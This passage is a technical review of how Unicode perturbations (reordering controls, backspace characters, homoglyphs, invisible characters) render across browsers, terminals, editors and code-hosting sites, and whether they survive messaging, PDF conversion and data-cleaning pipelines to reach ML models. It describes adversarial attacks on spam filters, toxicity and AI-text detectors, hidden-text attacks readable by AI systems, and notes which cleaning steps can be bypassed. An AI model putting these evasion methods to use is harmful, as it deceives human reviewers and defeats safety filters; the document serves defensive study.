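Users can also turn reordering off. *Unicode confusables and reordering characters considered harmful* (Gutov, 2021) quotes a developer's advice that people who don't need right-to-left text can disable reordering in the Emacs editor. Some already did so to make the display faster. With reordering off, they would see account 4321. Many terminals also lack full support for bidirectional text, and some code editors changed how they show the control characters after Boucher and a colleague used them to disguise program code in an attack called Trojan Source. Reordering can also fail before the text reaches a renderer, as happened when researchers tried to send reordered text by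 text message.

These differences are about whether a program reorders text at all, or whether it shows the control characters. None involves two current browsers applying the algorithm and getting different orders, so it is plausible that browsers agree, as Boucher and colleagues expected.

### Strings that look alike in only one direction

UTS #39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), includes a test for confusable strings that takes paragraph direction into account. The test has four steps:

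1. Put the characters of each string into display order for a chosen paragraph direction.
2. Place accents and similar marks after their base letters.
3. Replace brackets and other symbols that the renderer would mirror with their mirror images.
4. Remove default-ignorable characters, replace the rest with their standard representatives, and compare the results.

The text direction can be set to left to right, right to left or the direction of the first letter. Two strings may be confusable in one direction but not in another.

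The Consortium's example uses no control characters. One string contains, in order, a Latin "A", the digit 1, a less-than sign and the Hebrew letter shin. The other contains a Greek capital alpha, shin, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. The two shins carry different dots, which the test treats as equivalent. In a left-to-right paragraph, the renderer reverses and mirrors the end of the second string, so both strings appear as A, 1, <, shin. In a right-to-left paragraph they look different. Read from left to right, the first appears as shin, >, A, 1 and the second as 1, <, shin, A.

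The account-number sentence behaves the same way. The altered version and a plain "Send money to account 1234" are confusable in a left-to-right paragraph but not in a right-to-left one. The Consortium's default is left to right when the direction is unknown, so a filter that uses the default would catch this pair. It could miss a pair that looks alike only on an Arabic or Hebrew page.

### What backspace, delete and carriage return do

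Pressing backspace in a text editor removes a letter from the stored text. In a deletion attack, the letter and the backspace character both stay in the text, and whether the letter disappears depends on the display software.

| Character | In a terminal | In a document |
|---|---|---|
| Backspace, U+0008 | Moves the cursor back one column | Stays in the text and removes nothing |
| Delete, U+007F | Usually does nothing when a program prints it | Stays in the text and removes nothing |
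| Carriage return, U+000D | Moves the cursor to the start of the line | Usually forms part of a line break |

Even in a terminal, a letter followed by a backspace character disappears only when the next character overwrites it, so the letter stays on the screen if the text ends there.

Carriage return is similarly limited because it hides earlier text only where later text overwrites it. In the example from Boucher and colleagues, "Hello" is followed by a carriage return and "Goodbye World", and the reader sees only "Goodbye World" because it is longer. If the two texts were swapped, a terminal would show "Helloye World".

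Python's print() function also keeps every letter, although *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken* names it as a setting where deletions work. It sends all the characters to the terminal, and the terminal moves the cursor in response to the deletion characters. If the output goes to a file, the file contains all the letters.

A carriage return doesn't make browsers go back to the start of the line and overwrite the text there. jfkthame (2017), in *Question re white space processing rules for U+000D*, found that Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Edge all discarded a lone carriage return. A shared browser test, Rivoal's *U+000D must be treated the same as U+0020*, instead requires browsers to treat it as a space, which also leaves the text before it visible.

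### How browsers draw control characters

CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, requires that all control characters except tabs, line feeds, carriage returns and line-break sequences "must be rendered as a visible glyph" (quoted in jfkthame, 2022). If the font's glyph is invisible, the browser has to make a visible one. The rule covers backspace and delete.

An earlier draft said the opposite, and Clark objected that this conflicted with Unicode's advice. Eklund (2015) later announced in *Intent to Implement* that Chrome would start to render these characters.

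Browsers have followed the rule only in part:

| Browser | Treatment of a stray control character | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Release and Beta | Hidden by default | 2026 |
| Firefox Nightly, the daily test version | Box containing the character's code | 2026 |
| Chrome | Depends on the font and possibly the platform | 2022 |
| Safari's engine, WebKit | Visible after fixes, with exceptions in some versions | 2021–2024 |

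Mozilla's *Experimental features in Firefox* lists the boxes as a feature that Nightly has had since version 43. Users of the ordinary release can turn them on in the settings, but few are likely to. In 2017 someone sent Mozilla screenshots of U+007F in Firefox 51 and in Nightly, which differed because of this feature. In an open request, *enable the preference to make stray control characters visible*, jfkthame asks for the boxes in the release version too.

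Chrome passes control characters to the font as if they were printable. Some fonts have an invisible glyph for them, while others produce a box or another symbol. The request to Mozilla records that one version of Chrome showed boxes on Windows and nothing on macOS. Ishii (2022), who works on Chrome's engine, found the same difference for the null character, U+0000, and confirmed that Chrome had not implemented the requirement to make every such character visible. Chrome still had not done so in December 2022, when fantasai (2022) opened an issue, *Visible Control Characters Shipping Coordination*, to coordinate the change among browsers.

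In *Control characters (Unicode category Cc) should be rendered visibly*, Maxfield (2015) asked for the change in WebKit, then committed it in August and September 2021. Goldmints-Orlov (2021) then reported that two versions of WebKit for Linux and embedded devices still drew nothing for most control characters. In *ComplexTextController*, Fujii (2024) found another part of the engine that needed the same fix, and WebKit's developers have since made it.

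These results contradict Boucher and colleagues' argument that fonts can't affect deletions. Some fonts contain glyphs for control characters, and Chrome uses them.

### Who would miss a deletion?

Hiding the backspace doesn't hide the letter before it. The insult that Boucher and colleagues tested on a toxicity detector contains five extra letters, each followed by a backspace:

| Display | What the reader sees |
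|---|---|
| Terminal | You are a coward and a fool. |
| Browser that hides backspaces | You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol. |
| Browser that draws boxes | You ak□re aq□ A□coward and a fov□J□ol. |

The reader therefore sees misspellings in the sentence under every browser setting described here. The dispute over the CSS rule affects only whether boxes appear as well.

The claim that deletions are generally platform-independent holds, at most, for terminals and programs that copy their behaviour. Someone reading a program's output or a log file in a terminal might miss a deletion, but they would see the stray letters in a browser or any other program that doesn't move the cursor back for a backspace.

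TextAttack describes its deletion attack as producing "visually similar" text. But a moderator working in a browser sees a series of spelling mistakes. Boucher and colleagues themselves say such mistakes look out of place when other attacks use them.

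## How do terminals, code editors and code-hosting sites display these characters?

A terminal can hide a deletion perturbation that remains visible in a browser. Terminals also display the other classes of perturbation differently because they place text on a grid of equal cells. Since 2021, several code editors and code-hosting sites have begun to mark characters they used to hide, so a string that looks normal in one tool may carry a warning in another.

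### Text on a grid

Browsers take the width of a letter from the font, but terminals give each character one cell, two cells or none. Latin letters take one, Chinese characters and most emoji take two, and accents stored as separate characters take none. The terminal gets these numbers from a table, which may not match the font. If a fallback font supplies a glyph that is too wide for its cell, the terminal has to shrink it, cut it off or let it overlap the next letter.

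The program that sends the text often has its own width table, for example to line up columns. If the two tables disagree about a character, everything after it on the line can be out of place. Suppose a program counts the zero-width space (U+200B) as no cells, but the terminal gives it one:

```
Widths agree            Terminal gives U+200B a cell

| paypal | sent |       | pay pal | sent |
| google | sent |       | google | sent |
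```

The gap and the crooked border both reveal the character. If the terminal also treats U+200B as zero cells wide, the reader sees nothing unusual.

Look-alike letters can cause a similar problem. Unicode gives many Greek and Cyrillic letters, including the Cyrillic "а", an "ambiguous" width, because older East Asian fonts drew them as wide as Chinese characters. Some terminals have a setting that makes these letters two cells wide. With that setting, "paypal" with one Cyrillic "а" is seven cells wide instead of six.

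The grid also removes some clues that a browser would show. Terminals don't kern, so a Cyrillic letter with the same outline as a Latin one leaves no uneven gap. They also wrap plain output at the right-hand edge, even in the middle of a word, so a U+200B in "transfer" doesn't change where the line breaks.

Bidirectional text is hard to fit into a terminal's grid because a program can choose which cell a character goes in, and a terminal that reorders the text afterwards may move characters away from where the program put them. Some terminals reorder text anyway, but the account-number attack fails in those that don't.

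### How well do terminals handle character widths?

In *State of Terminal Emulators in 2025*, Quast (2025) compared terminals using ucs-detect, a program that prints text and then queries the terminal for its cursor position. It compares the result with the position predicted by wcwidth, a Python library that Quast helps maintain. Ghostty and Kitty scored highest and were the only terminals that correctly supported U+FE0E, the variation selector that requests a plain symbol instead of an emoji.

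ucs-detect also publishes a page of results for each terminal. The table below uses its pages for *WindowsTerminal*, *TeraTerm*, *alacritty*, *Apple_Terminal*, *terminology*, *LXTerminal* and *Terminator*. Each figure is the share of tests in which the cursor was where wcwidth predicted.

| Terminal | Wide characters | Emoji joined by U+200D | Emoji with U+FE0F | Text in many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
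| Windows Terminal 1.24 | 93.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Tera Term 5.6.0 | 93.9% | 96.3% | 50% | 90.6% |
| Alacritty | 94.9% | 1.0% | 50% | 92.8% |
| Apple Terminal 465 | 94.9% | 0% | 50% | 90.4% |
| Terminology 1.13.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% | 72.9% |
| LXTerminal 0.4.1 | 54.9% | 0.7% | 50% | 92.3% |
| Terminator 2.1.3 | 54.9% | 0.7% | 50% | 91.0% |

The largest differences are in joined emoji. A family of three people, stored as three emoji with joiners between them, should take up two cells. A terminal that doesn't combine them may use six, which moves the rest of the line four columns to the right. LXTerminal and Terminator have the same low score for wide characters, probably because both use VTE, the terminal component of the GNOME desktop.

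We can infer little from these scores about attacks on English text. A terminal can fail the emoji test because it counts each emoji separately, but still display a stray U+200D in an English word without giving it a cell. ucs-detect measures cursor positions, not pixels, so a terminal can also pass while drawing the wrong glyph. None of the scores covers how terminals order bidirectional text.

Differences between terminals are unlikely to disappear soon. Quast reports that terminal developers disagree about the widths of individual characters and even about whether to support emoji. A Unicode working group on terminals had yet to publish a standard. According to the documentation for another test program, on raku.land, no terminal had displayed the program's test pattern perfectly as of October 2025.

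Some scripts are hard to read in a terminal even without an attack. In one of Quast's examples, text in the Khün language looks clearly different in the terminal Contour than in the desktop editor Kate. A reader used to badly drawn text may be less likely to notice one more misplaced mark.

### Raw output, pagers and visible codes

A command such as `cat` sends a file's characters straight to the terminal, while a pager, which shows a long text one screen at a time, processes them first. By default, `less`, the usual pager on Linux and macOS, removes most backspaces together with the letter before each one. A deletion attack can therefore work in `less` even at the end of a text, where the terminal alone would leave the last letter visible.

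With the `-U` option, the pager `less` prints each backspace as ^H. The insult with five deletions then appears as "You ak^Hre aq^H A^Hcoward and a fov^HJ^Hol." In recent versions, `-U` also reveals Unicode's formatting characters, including U+200B and the bidirectional controls.

The text editor Vim shows bidirectional controls as codes by default and doesn't reorder the text, according to Boucher. The account-number message would appear in it as "Send money to account <202e>4321", with the control visible and the digits in their stored order.

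### Trojan Source in ten editors

The largest comparison of editors comes from Boucher and Ross Anderson's work on Trojan Source, an attack that places bidirectional controls in a program's comments and quoted text. A reviewer sees the code in one order, while the compiler processes it in another. The attack worked in all 12 programming languages they tested.

In October 2021 they opened their examples in ten code editors and on three code-hosting sites, using Windows 10, macOS Big Sur and Ubuntu 20.04. "Deceptive" in the table means the reader saw the order the attacker intended, with no sign of the control characters.

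| Tool | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Atom | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Sublime Text | Not reordered | Not reordered | Not reordered |
| Notepad++ | Control shown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Eclipse | Garbled | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| IntelliJ | Control shown | Control shown | Control shown |
| Visual Studio | Garbled | Deceptive | Not tested |
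| Xcode | Not tested | Deceptive | Not tested |
| Vim | Garbled | Code shown | Code shown |
| Emacs | Deceptive | Underscores shown | Deceptive |
| GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab | Deceptive in Chrome, Firefox and Edge | Deceptive in Chrome, Firefox and Edge; wrong order in Safari | Deceptive in Chrome and Firefox |

The attack produced the intended display in 12 of the 25 combinations of editor and operating system, although the study's website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, states that these encodings "produce no visual artifacts".

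Eclipse, Visual Studio, Vim and Emacs each gave different results on different operating systems. Vim and Emacs can run inside a terminal or in their own window, which may explain some of the variation. A threat model therefore needs to name the operating system as well as the editor.

On the same Mac, Safari displayed the characters in a different order from Chrome, Firefox and Edge on all three sites. Browsers therefore didn't always agree on bidirectional text in 2021, which also matters for ordinary web pages. The cause may have been Safari's handling of isolates, and later versions may behave differently.

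Homoglyphs were much more reliable. Boucher and Anderson replaced the Latin "H" in a function name with its Cyrillic look-alike, and the name looked normal in 23 of the 25 editor tests. Both exceptions were on Windows, where Eclipse showed a missing glyph and Vim drew the letter wrongly. The name also looked normal on all three websites in every browser tested, including Safari.

Some of the deceptive displays still contained clues. In some editors, which colour comments and code differently, the colours looked wrong near the control characters. The cursor could also jump when someone moved it through the line with the arrow keys. Boucher expects most developers to miss such clues or not investigate them.

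### What editors mark by default

Boucher and Anderson privately warned the makers of the affected software before publishing the attack on 1 November 2021. Visual Studio Code's next three changes show how quickly an editor's display of the same string can change.

Visual Studio Code began showing bidirectional controls by default in *October 2021 (version 1.62)*. *November 2021 (version 1.63)* added highlighting for uncommon invisible characters and for characters that resemble ASCII ones, such as the Cyrillic "а". In February 2022, the editor removed this highlighting where the surrounding characters show that the text is in a non-ASCII script, because there had been too many false alarms (Visual Studio Code, 2022).

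Version 1.63 therefore marked a Cyrillic "а" in an English variable name, which version 1.62 did not. Version 1.63 could also mark a zero-width character in a Russian sentence, but version 1.65 could leave it unmarked again. The feature would also miss a Latin "a" in a Russian word, because the Latin letter is ASCII.

According to the November 2021 release notes, Visual Studio Code's detection also depends on the user's font and language settings, and the editor doesn't highlight these characters by default in Markdown, a common format for documentation. It highlights every non-ASCII character only in folders the user hasn't marked as trusted.

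Users can also turn the highlighting off. Halonen (2024), in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, advised users of the proof checker Lean to do so because the editor drew boxes around common mathematical symbols. In *Why some characters are marked out?*, a user of the code editor Cursor received the same advice after seeing marks in a file of game translations. Two people with the same version of an editor may therefore see the same file differently.

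Other editors made smaller changes. Emacs began to highlight suspicious uses of bidirectional controls, while Visual Studio and Sublime Text ignored the controls, according to Boucher. Ignoring them stops the attack but can make genuine Arabic or Hebrew text misleading. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) gives the example of an Arabic sentence meaning that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. The sentence appears to mean the reverse if an editor shows the controls without applying them.

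Leroy and Davis recommend that editors divide each line of code into units, such as names, numbers and comments. The editor keeps the units in a fixed order and applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only within each one. Control characters inside a comment then can't change how code outside the comment is ordered on screen. Visual Studio, and Visual Studio Code since version 1.66, mostly follow this method.

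The method protects the structure of a program but not the wording of a message. If the account-number sentence is inside a comment, the algorithm can still reverse its digits, so the reader also needs the editor to mark the control character.

### Warnings on code-hosting sites

GitHub introduced its first warning a day before Boucher and Anderson published the attack. According to GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), such text can make code run differently from how it appears. GitHub shows a banner above the file and a symbol beside each affected line, and readers can choose to see the control characters. Bitbucket replaces each control character with its character code, and GitLab replaces it with a small symbol.

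Müller (2023), in *Unicode tricks in pull requests*, tested all three sites two years later, using proposed code changes that contained a bidirectional control, a Cyrillic "а" in a variable name and an invisible Korean filler. All three sites marked only the control. Müller also found GitLab's symbol easy to mistake for a character that the font doesn't support. Müller's company offers a competing review tool, but it published the test files so that others could repeat the comparison.

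The result for GitLab conflicts with Boucher's thesis, which reports that GitLab highlights suspected homoglyphs in red. The two tests may have used different letters or different pages of the site, or GitLab may have changed its software between the tests.

On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text, noting that AI systems in particular may interpret such text differently from how it appears. GitHub suggests opening the file in Visual Studio Code, which highlights the characters by default. However, Markdown files may show no highlighting if Visual Studio Code's 2021 default still applies.

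| Tool | Bidirectional controls | Other invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning since October 2021 | Warning since May 2025 | No warning in May 2025 |
| GitLab | Symbol | Not marked in Müller's 2023 test | Conflicting reports |
| Bitbucket | Code | Not marked in Müller's 2023 test | Not marked in Müller's 2023 test |
| Visual Studio Code | Shown since version 1.62 | Highlighted since version 1.63, with exceptions | Highlighted since version 1.63, with exceptions |

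Sites probably started with bidirectional controls because warnings about them cause few false alarms. At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for controls left open in comments or quoted text. It found 7,444, or fewer than one in 100,000. Although 98.8 percent of the results were harmless, warnings this rare are unlikely to annoy many people. Homoglyphs are common in Greek, Russian and mathematical writing, so a warning for every one would appear far more often.

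The rule Freytag and colleagues propose for misplaced invisible characters could expose some of them without each site having to add a warning. It also covers a Korean filler that isn't next to an ordinary Korean character, so it would make the filler in Müller's test visible, though it wouldn't expose the Cyrillic "а".

### A look-alike letter in curl

In 2025, James Fuller, a contributor to the software project curl, proposed a large cleanup of some scripts in which he had replaced one ASCII letter in a web address with a look-alike. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automatic checks detected the change, which Fuller later revealed in a presentation.

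curl's *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) recreates the problem on GitHub by replacing a Latin "g" with an Armenian letter. GitHub's comparison of the old and new versions marks the line as changed, but the two letters look the same. The reader knows that something is different without being able to see what. Gitea, another code-hosting program, displayed a similar replacement with a warning.

This is stronger than most evidence in the literature because the reviewers were doing their normal work and nobody had warned them. But the letter was part of a large change, in which people could also have missed an ordinary spelling mistake, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the similarity of the letters rather than the reviewers' limited attention.

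GitHub's new warning about hidden text didn't help, because homoglyphs are visible. After curl published its account, GitHub told the project that it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, curl added an automatic check that rejects non-ASCII characters unless they are on an approved list or in certain files. This works for curl because nearly all its files are plain ASCII, but a forum with Russian or Persian comments couldn't use such a strict rule.

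### Malicious packages with invisible code

In October 2025, the security company Koi Security discovered GlassWorm, malware that spread through extensions for Visual Studio Code. The attackers had stored part of its code as invisible characters. According to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*, Koi's software detected unusual behaviour in one extension, so the discovery didn't depend on someone spotting the characters. iTnews counted more than 10,700 downloads of seven extensions, and Endor Labs, another security company, later counted more than 35,000.

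Endor Labs' *Invisible Threats and the Blind Spots of Security* shows a file whose hidden part looks blank in Visual Studio Code but is visible in a hex editor, which displays the value of every byte. Visual Studio Code should highlight uncommon invisible characters by default, so the researchers may have turned the feature off, or it may not have covered these characters in that file.

The attackers returned within weeks. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) lists three more infected extensions with over 10,000 downloads in total. Techzine reports that Open VSX, the site that distributed the extensions, responded by scanning new extensions when developers publish them.

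A larger wave reached GitHub the following spring. Goodin (2026), in *Supply-chain attack using invisible code hits GitHub and other repositories*, reports that Aikido Security found 151 malicious packages uploaded between 3 and 9 March. GitHub had added its warning about hidden text ten months earlier, but the warning appears when someone views a file on the website, so a developer who installs a package without opening its files there wouldn't see it.

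The download figures don't show how many people read the code and noticed nothing. Most people install an extension without reading its files, so even a visible attack could have reached many of them. The side-by-side display from Endor Labs is more useful evidence about visibility, but it covers only one file in one editor setup.

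## Which perturbations survive messaging, copying and PDF conversion?

Invisible characters and homoglyphs have survived text messaging, but a reordering control failed in the one messaging test that included it. Invisible characters also survive posting on large websites, but most don't survive conversion to PDF.

An attack on a text that someone else will read has two destinations. The altered characters have to reach the model, and the text has to reach the reader looking normal. For a spam text message, the two routes separate after the phone network:

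```
                           messaging app --> screen --> reader
                         /
sender --> phone network
                         \
                           spam filter --> tokenizer --> model
```

Each program that handles the text can strip a character, replace it or reveal it, and the effect on an attack depends on which program does so. If the network strips a zero-width space, the reader and the spam filter both get the plain message, so the attack fails. It also fails if only the filter strips the character. But if only the messaging app strips it, the attacker benefits, because the filter still receives the character and the reader can't see any trace of it.

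Messaging apps can also reveal a perturbation. Aleph Security (2021) tested how they display look-alike links, including "ßooking.com". An app could leave this link unchanged, show it as "ssooking.com", or show it in Punycode as "xn--ooking-9sa.com". Some apps added a warning or made suspicious links unclickable.

### Preserved, invisible and received

Tests of whether a perturbation survives can blur three properties:

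- A character is **preserved** if a later program can still find it in the text.
- It is **invisible** if the text looks the same with it as without it.
- A model **receives** it if the character changes the tokens that the model gets.

Whether a character is invisible, whether it survives copying and whether a language model receives it are separate questions. A text file preserves the Arabic number sign (U+0600), which belongs to the same Unicode category as the zero-width characters, but it has a visible glyph. A zero-width character in a PDF can be invisible but missing from copied text. The tokenizer of T5-small, an older language model from Google, ignores six invisible characters, so the model doesn't receive them even if every earlier program preserves them.

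A program can also receive a character and ignore it. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, published altered copies of 100 Wikipedia articles and searched for their plain titles. Google usually found the copies that had U+200C or U+200D between all the letters. Bing generally didn't, so the same preserved characters could hide a page from one search engine but not the other.

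### A delivery test with three phones

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* found that the invisible characters and homoglyphs it tested arrived by both SMS and RCS, a newer messaging system that runs over the internet, and rendered alike on a Samsung Galaxy A52 and an iPhone 15 Pro Max. The researchers used a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra to send ten messages per attack type to each phone over each system, or 40 deliveries per type, and looked at every message on the receiving phone.

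Looking at a message can't confirm that an invisible character arrived, because the message would look the same if the network had stripped it. The paper's spam-filter results provide better evidence. Mezo, a spam-filtering app on the Android phone, recognised 89.6 percent of the unaltered spam but only 42.6 percent after the researchers added invisible characters. For two apps on the iPhone, the rate fell from about 79 percent to about 46 percent. If the network had stripped the characters, the apps would have received the original spam and recognised as much of it as before.

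The reordering attack failed because the sending software corrupted the control character during composition. The character never left the sender intact, so the test doesn't show how phone networks or receiving phones would handle it. The fault may be specific to the researchers' setup. They automated the sending with Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, so they probably composed the messages in the browser version of Google Messages. A spammer using a bulk-messaging service would use different software.

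The paper still reports reordering scores for the phone apps, including 31.7 percent for Mezo, and says it includes them for completeness. It's unclear how the apps received a control character that the researchers couldn't send. The scores may be for the corrupted messages.

At 95 percent confidence, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent, and 40 in 40 with a rate of up to about 7 percent. These figures assume that failures happen independently, but a carrier that strips zero-width characters would probably do so in every message. Sending more messages over the same route therefore wouldn't show whether other carriers strip them. The researchers used one SIM card, one sending phone and one country, and they leave a test across several carriers to future work.

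### From 235 candidates to 130

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested many more characters in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. They wanted to help writers find out whether someone had trained a language model on their documents. The writer hides sequences of invisible characters in the documents and later checks whether the model reproduces them. As in an attack, the text has to look unchanged and the characters have to reach the model.

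The researchers started with the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories, which they considered the most likely to be invisible. They displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. They rejected 105 of them (45 percent), including U+202E, the right-to-left override, because they showed a glyph or changed the layout in at least one of the three settings. That left 130.

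Li and colleagues write that the invisibility of the 130 characters "may be context-dependent". For example, U+202D, the left-to-right override, changes nothing in an ordinary English sentence but can rearrange an Arabic one. The researchers removed the nine remaining bidirectional controls before their main experiments, leaving 121.

### Into a PDF and out again

A PDF usually stores glyphs, their positions, and a table for turning the glyphs back into characters. If the font has no glyph for an invisible character, the file may contain nothing from which a program could recover that character.

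Li and colleagues created a PDF with the Python library ReportLab and extracted its text with another library, PyMuPDF. With the font DejaVu Sans, 20 of the 130 characters were both invisible on the page and recoverable from the file. With Helvetica, the file contained only two. ReportLab's built-in Helvetica covers little beyond Western European text, which probably explains the difference.

The total of 20 includes only characters that were both preserved and invisible. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 110 disappeared and how many left a visible mark. This matters to an attacker because a missing character only makes the attack fail, while a row of boxes could alert the reader.

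The researchers then copied the text from five PDF viewers. The table includes these results and those from the websites discussed below.

| Source of the text | Invisible characters recovered, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| PDF in DejaVu Sans, extracted with PyMuPDF | 20 |
| Same PDF, copied from Evince or Gmail's viewer | 20 |
| Same PDF, copied from Chrome | 19 |
| Same PDF, copied from Acrobat Reader | 6 |
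| Same PDF, copied from Firefox | 0 |
| Copied from LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia or GitHub | 130 |
| Page source of Wikipedia | 130 |
| Page source of LinkedIn | 25 directly and 105 as written codes |
| Page source of Reddit | 0 directly and 130 as written codes |

Two people can therefore copy the same sentence from the same PDF and paste different strings into a translator. Someone who uses Firefox would paste clean text and get an ordinary translation. An attacker can avoid this uncertainty if the victim's system extracts the text automatically, as a program that screens job applications might. Boucher and colleagues name document parsing as one of two ways altered text can enter a model. The PDF of their own paper shows that this can work, since text extracted from it still contains a long run of zero-width characters in the title.

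### From a website to a model

Li and colleagues also put the 130 characters into posts, articles or documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. They recovered all 130 from every site by copying and pasting, so the sites preserve the characters, but readers may still see something unusual. GitHub, for example, now adds a warning to files with hidden text.

Many programs collect text from the page source instead of from the screen. In the source, Reddit wrote all 130 invisible characters as codes made of ordinary letters, digits and symbols, and LinkedIn did the same with 105. A browser converts these codes back into invisible characters. A program that doesn't convert them would give the model a string of visible characters in the middle of a word. The model would still get an unusual input, but not the one the attacker had prepared.

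Developers often clean collected text before training a model on it. Li and colleagues reconstructed the cleaning steps of six large training datasets. Only the Pile's steps removed any of the characters, and they removed seven, including U+FEFF. Some of the other pipelines may give text with invisible characters a lower quality score and discard the whole document.

Other pipelines remove different characters. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for scanned books that deletes U+200B and U+FEFF but keeps U+200C and U+200D for the scripts that need them. An attacker could get past this pipeline by using U+200C instead of U+200B.

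A stricter cleaning step can undo nearly all of these perturbations. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested one for detectors of AI-written text that removes zero-width characters and uses a table of 47 pairs to turn homoglyphs back into the letters they imitate. After a zero-width attack, it restored 97 percent of the documents byte for byte. The rest differed only because the step also standardised some characters from the original text. One detector's false-positive rate fell from 98.5 percent to 1 percent. The cleaning only affects the text the detector receives, so the reader's copy can stay exactly as the attacker wrote it.

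Li and colleagues placed each of 130 characters between an "A" and a "B" and asked the free public versions of three chatbots to repeat the text exactly. DeepSeek reproduced all 130. Mistral's Le Chat reproduced all 130 from typed text but returned written codes in place of the characters when given a text file. ChatGPT reproduced 32 from typed text and 33 from a file.

If a chatbot repeats a character, the model must have received it. If the character is missing from the reply, the model may still have received it, because the website could have removed it from the answer or the model could have failed to copy it. The researchers first posted the paper in October 2025, and the companies may have changed their filters since.

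### Copying and pasting

Some attacks depend on a reader copying the perturbed text. In their search-engine study, Boucher and colleagues give the example of someone who promotes an unproven drug on social media and hides extra characters in its name. A reader who copies the name into a search engine gets the attacker's websites, because only they contain the altered spelling. The attack fails if the reader types the name instead, but the researchers point out that the attack doesn't have to deceive everyone.

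Copying only part of a text can also break a perturbation. In the account-number example, a reader who selects only the digits may leave out the control character before them, and the pasted text then shows 4321.

Deletions rarely survive copying from a terminal, where they work best. Suppose someone stores "fool" with an extra "J" and a backspace after "fo". Terminals normally store only the latest character in each cell, so the copied text is "fool". Copying from a browser keeps the "J", but the 2023 search-engine study found visible traces of deletions in most browsers.

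A deletion can still reach both a human reader and an AI system if nobody has to copy the text. For example, an engineer might view a log file in a terminal while an AI system reads the file directly. The engineer sees "fool", but the AI system also receives the stray letter and the backspace.

### Attacks with no human reader

An attacker who sends text straight to a model's API, the interface programs use to access it, can avoid the clipboard, the PDF viewer and the messaging app. This makes all four classes of perturbation easier to deliver, but there may be no human reader to deceive.

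Someone who sends a chatbot an altered request to get around its refusals already knows what the request contains, so visible misspellings would work just as well if they had the same effect on the model. The same is true of many attacks meant to slow a service down, unless an employee later reads the requests.

A moderation service can also receive text through an API, but other people may then read the same text. If a forum sends each comment to the service and publishes the ones that pass, whether readers notice the change depends on how the forum's web page displays it. Deletions would therefore be a poor choice, even though the API delivers them intact.

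Several results in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* also come from tests that didn't display the text. The researchers sent text to three online anti-spam services through their APIs and ran 11 downloaded models on their own computers. Reordering lowered the accuracy of one of those models from 97.7 to 39 percent, but the researchers couldn't send that perturbation from their phone.

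## Do people notice the changes?

How likely a human reader is to notice altered text depends on what they are doing as well as on what the screen shows. In experiments, people have missed plainly visible changes and have flagged unaltered text as suspicious.

### Four different tasks

Suppose an attacker replaces one "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", and a fallback font draws it slightly too wide. People could come across the word in four ways:

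| Task | Example | What affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two versions | A reviewer sees the old and new text together | The original shows how the word should look |
| Spotting an oddity without the original | A moderator checks a comment | The reader has only the neighbouring letters and their own memory |
| Reading for meaning | A customer reads an email about a payment | The reader is thinking about the message, and the context helps them identify odd letters |
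| Searching after a warning | An investigator examines the email | The reader looks for longer and can enlarge the text, but may also suspect normal letters |

If people can't tell two letters apart side by side, they will probably also miss the substitution in an email, where they have no original to compare it with. Without the original, readers may even miss a difference that would be obvious side by side, though they may find it within seconds after a warning.

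Warnings also make people more willing to say that something is wrong, so an experiment needs to include unaltered text. If participants flag 60 percent of the altered messages and 60 percent of the unaltered ones, they can't tell the two apart, even though the first figure alone looks like successful detection.

### Comparing characters side by side

For *ShamFinder*, Suzuki and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw an image of two characters in GNU Unifont and rated them on a five-point scale from "very distinct" (1) to "very confusing" (5).

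The researchers ran the first experiment to find a suitable limit on the number of differing pixels. Ten workers rated 20 pairs at each difference from zero to eight pixels. At four pixels the median rating was 4, or "confusing", and the mean was 3.57. At five pixels the median fell to 2, or "distinct", and the mean to 2.57. With only 20 pairs at each step, the sharp drop may partly reflect which pairs the researchers happened to sample.

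The second experiment compared Unicode's confusables with ShamFinder's own pairs. Both sets had a median rating of 4, but workers rated the Unicode pairs slightly less confusable on average. They rated most random pairs "very distinct".

Unicode's pairs may have averaged lower partly because the list includes pairs that match in only some fonts, and the workers saw them only in Unifont. Each of ShamFinder's pairs received only about five ratings, so the results are more reliable for the lists as a whole than for any one pair.

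A worker could give a rating of 4 and still have seen a difference. Most of ShamFinder's look-alikes for "o" are accented versions of the letter, and someone can see an accent and still consider the two letters easy to confuse. The researchers also discarded every answer from anyone who called two identical glyphs distinct. This helps remove careless workers, but it also removes false alarms, which a study of whether people notice changes would need to count.

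Researchers have also tested altered letters in running text. *FontCode* (2017) describes a way to hide information in a document by slightly changing the shapes of its letters. In one of its two user studies, participants compared a changed letter with the standard font. In the other, they judged how changed letters affected the look of a whole paragraph. Because participants were asked about appearance, neither study shows how often an unsuspecting reader would notice a change.

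### The effect of neighbouring letters

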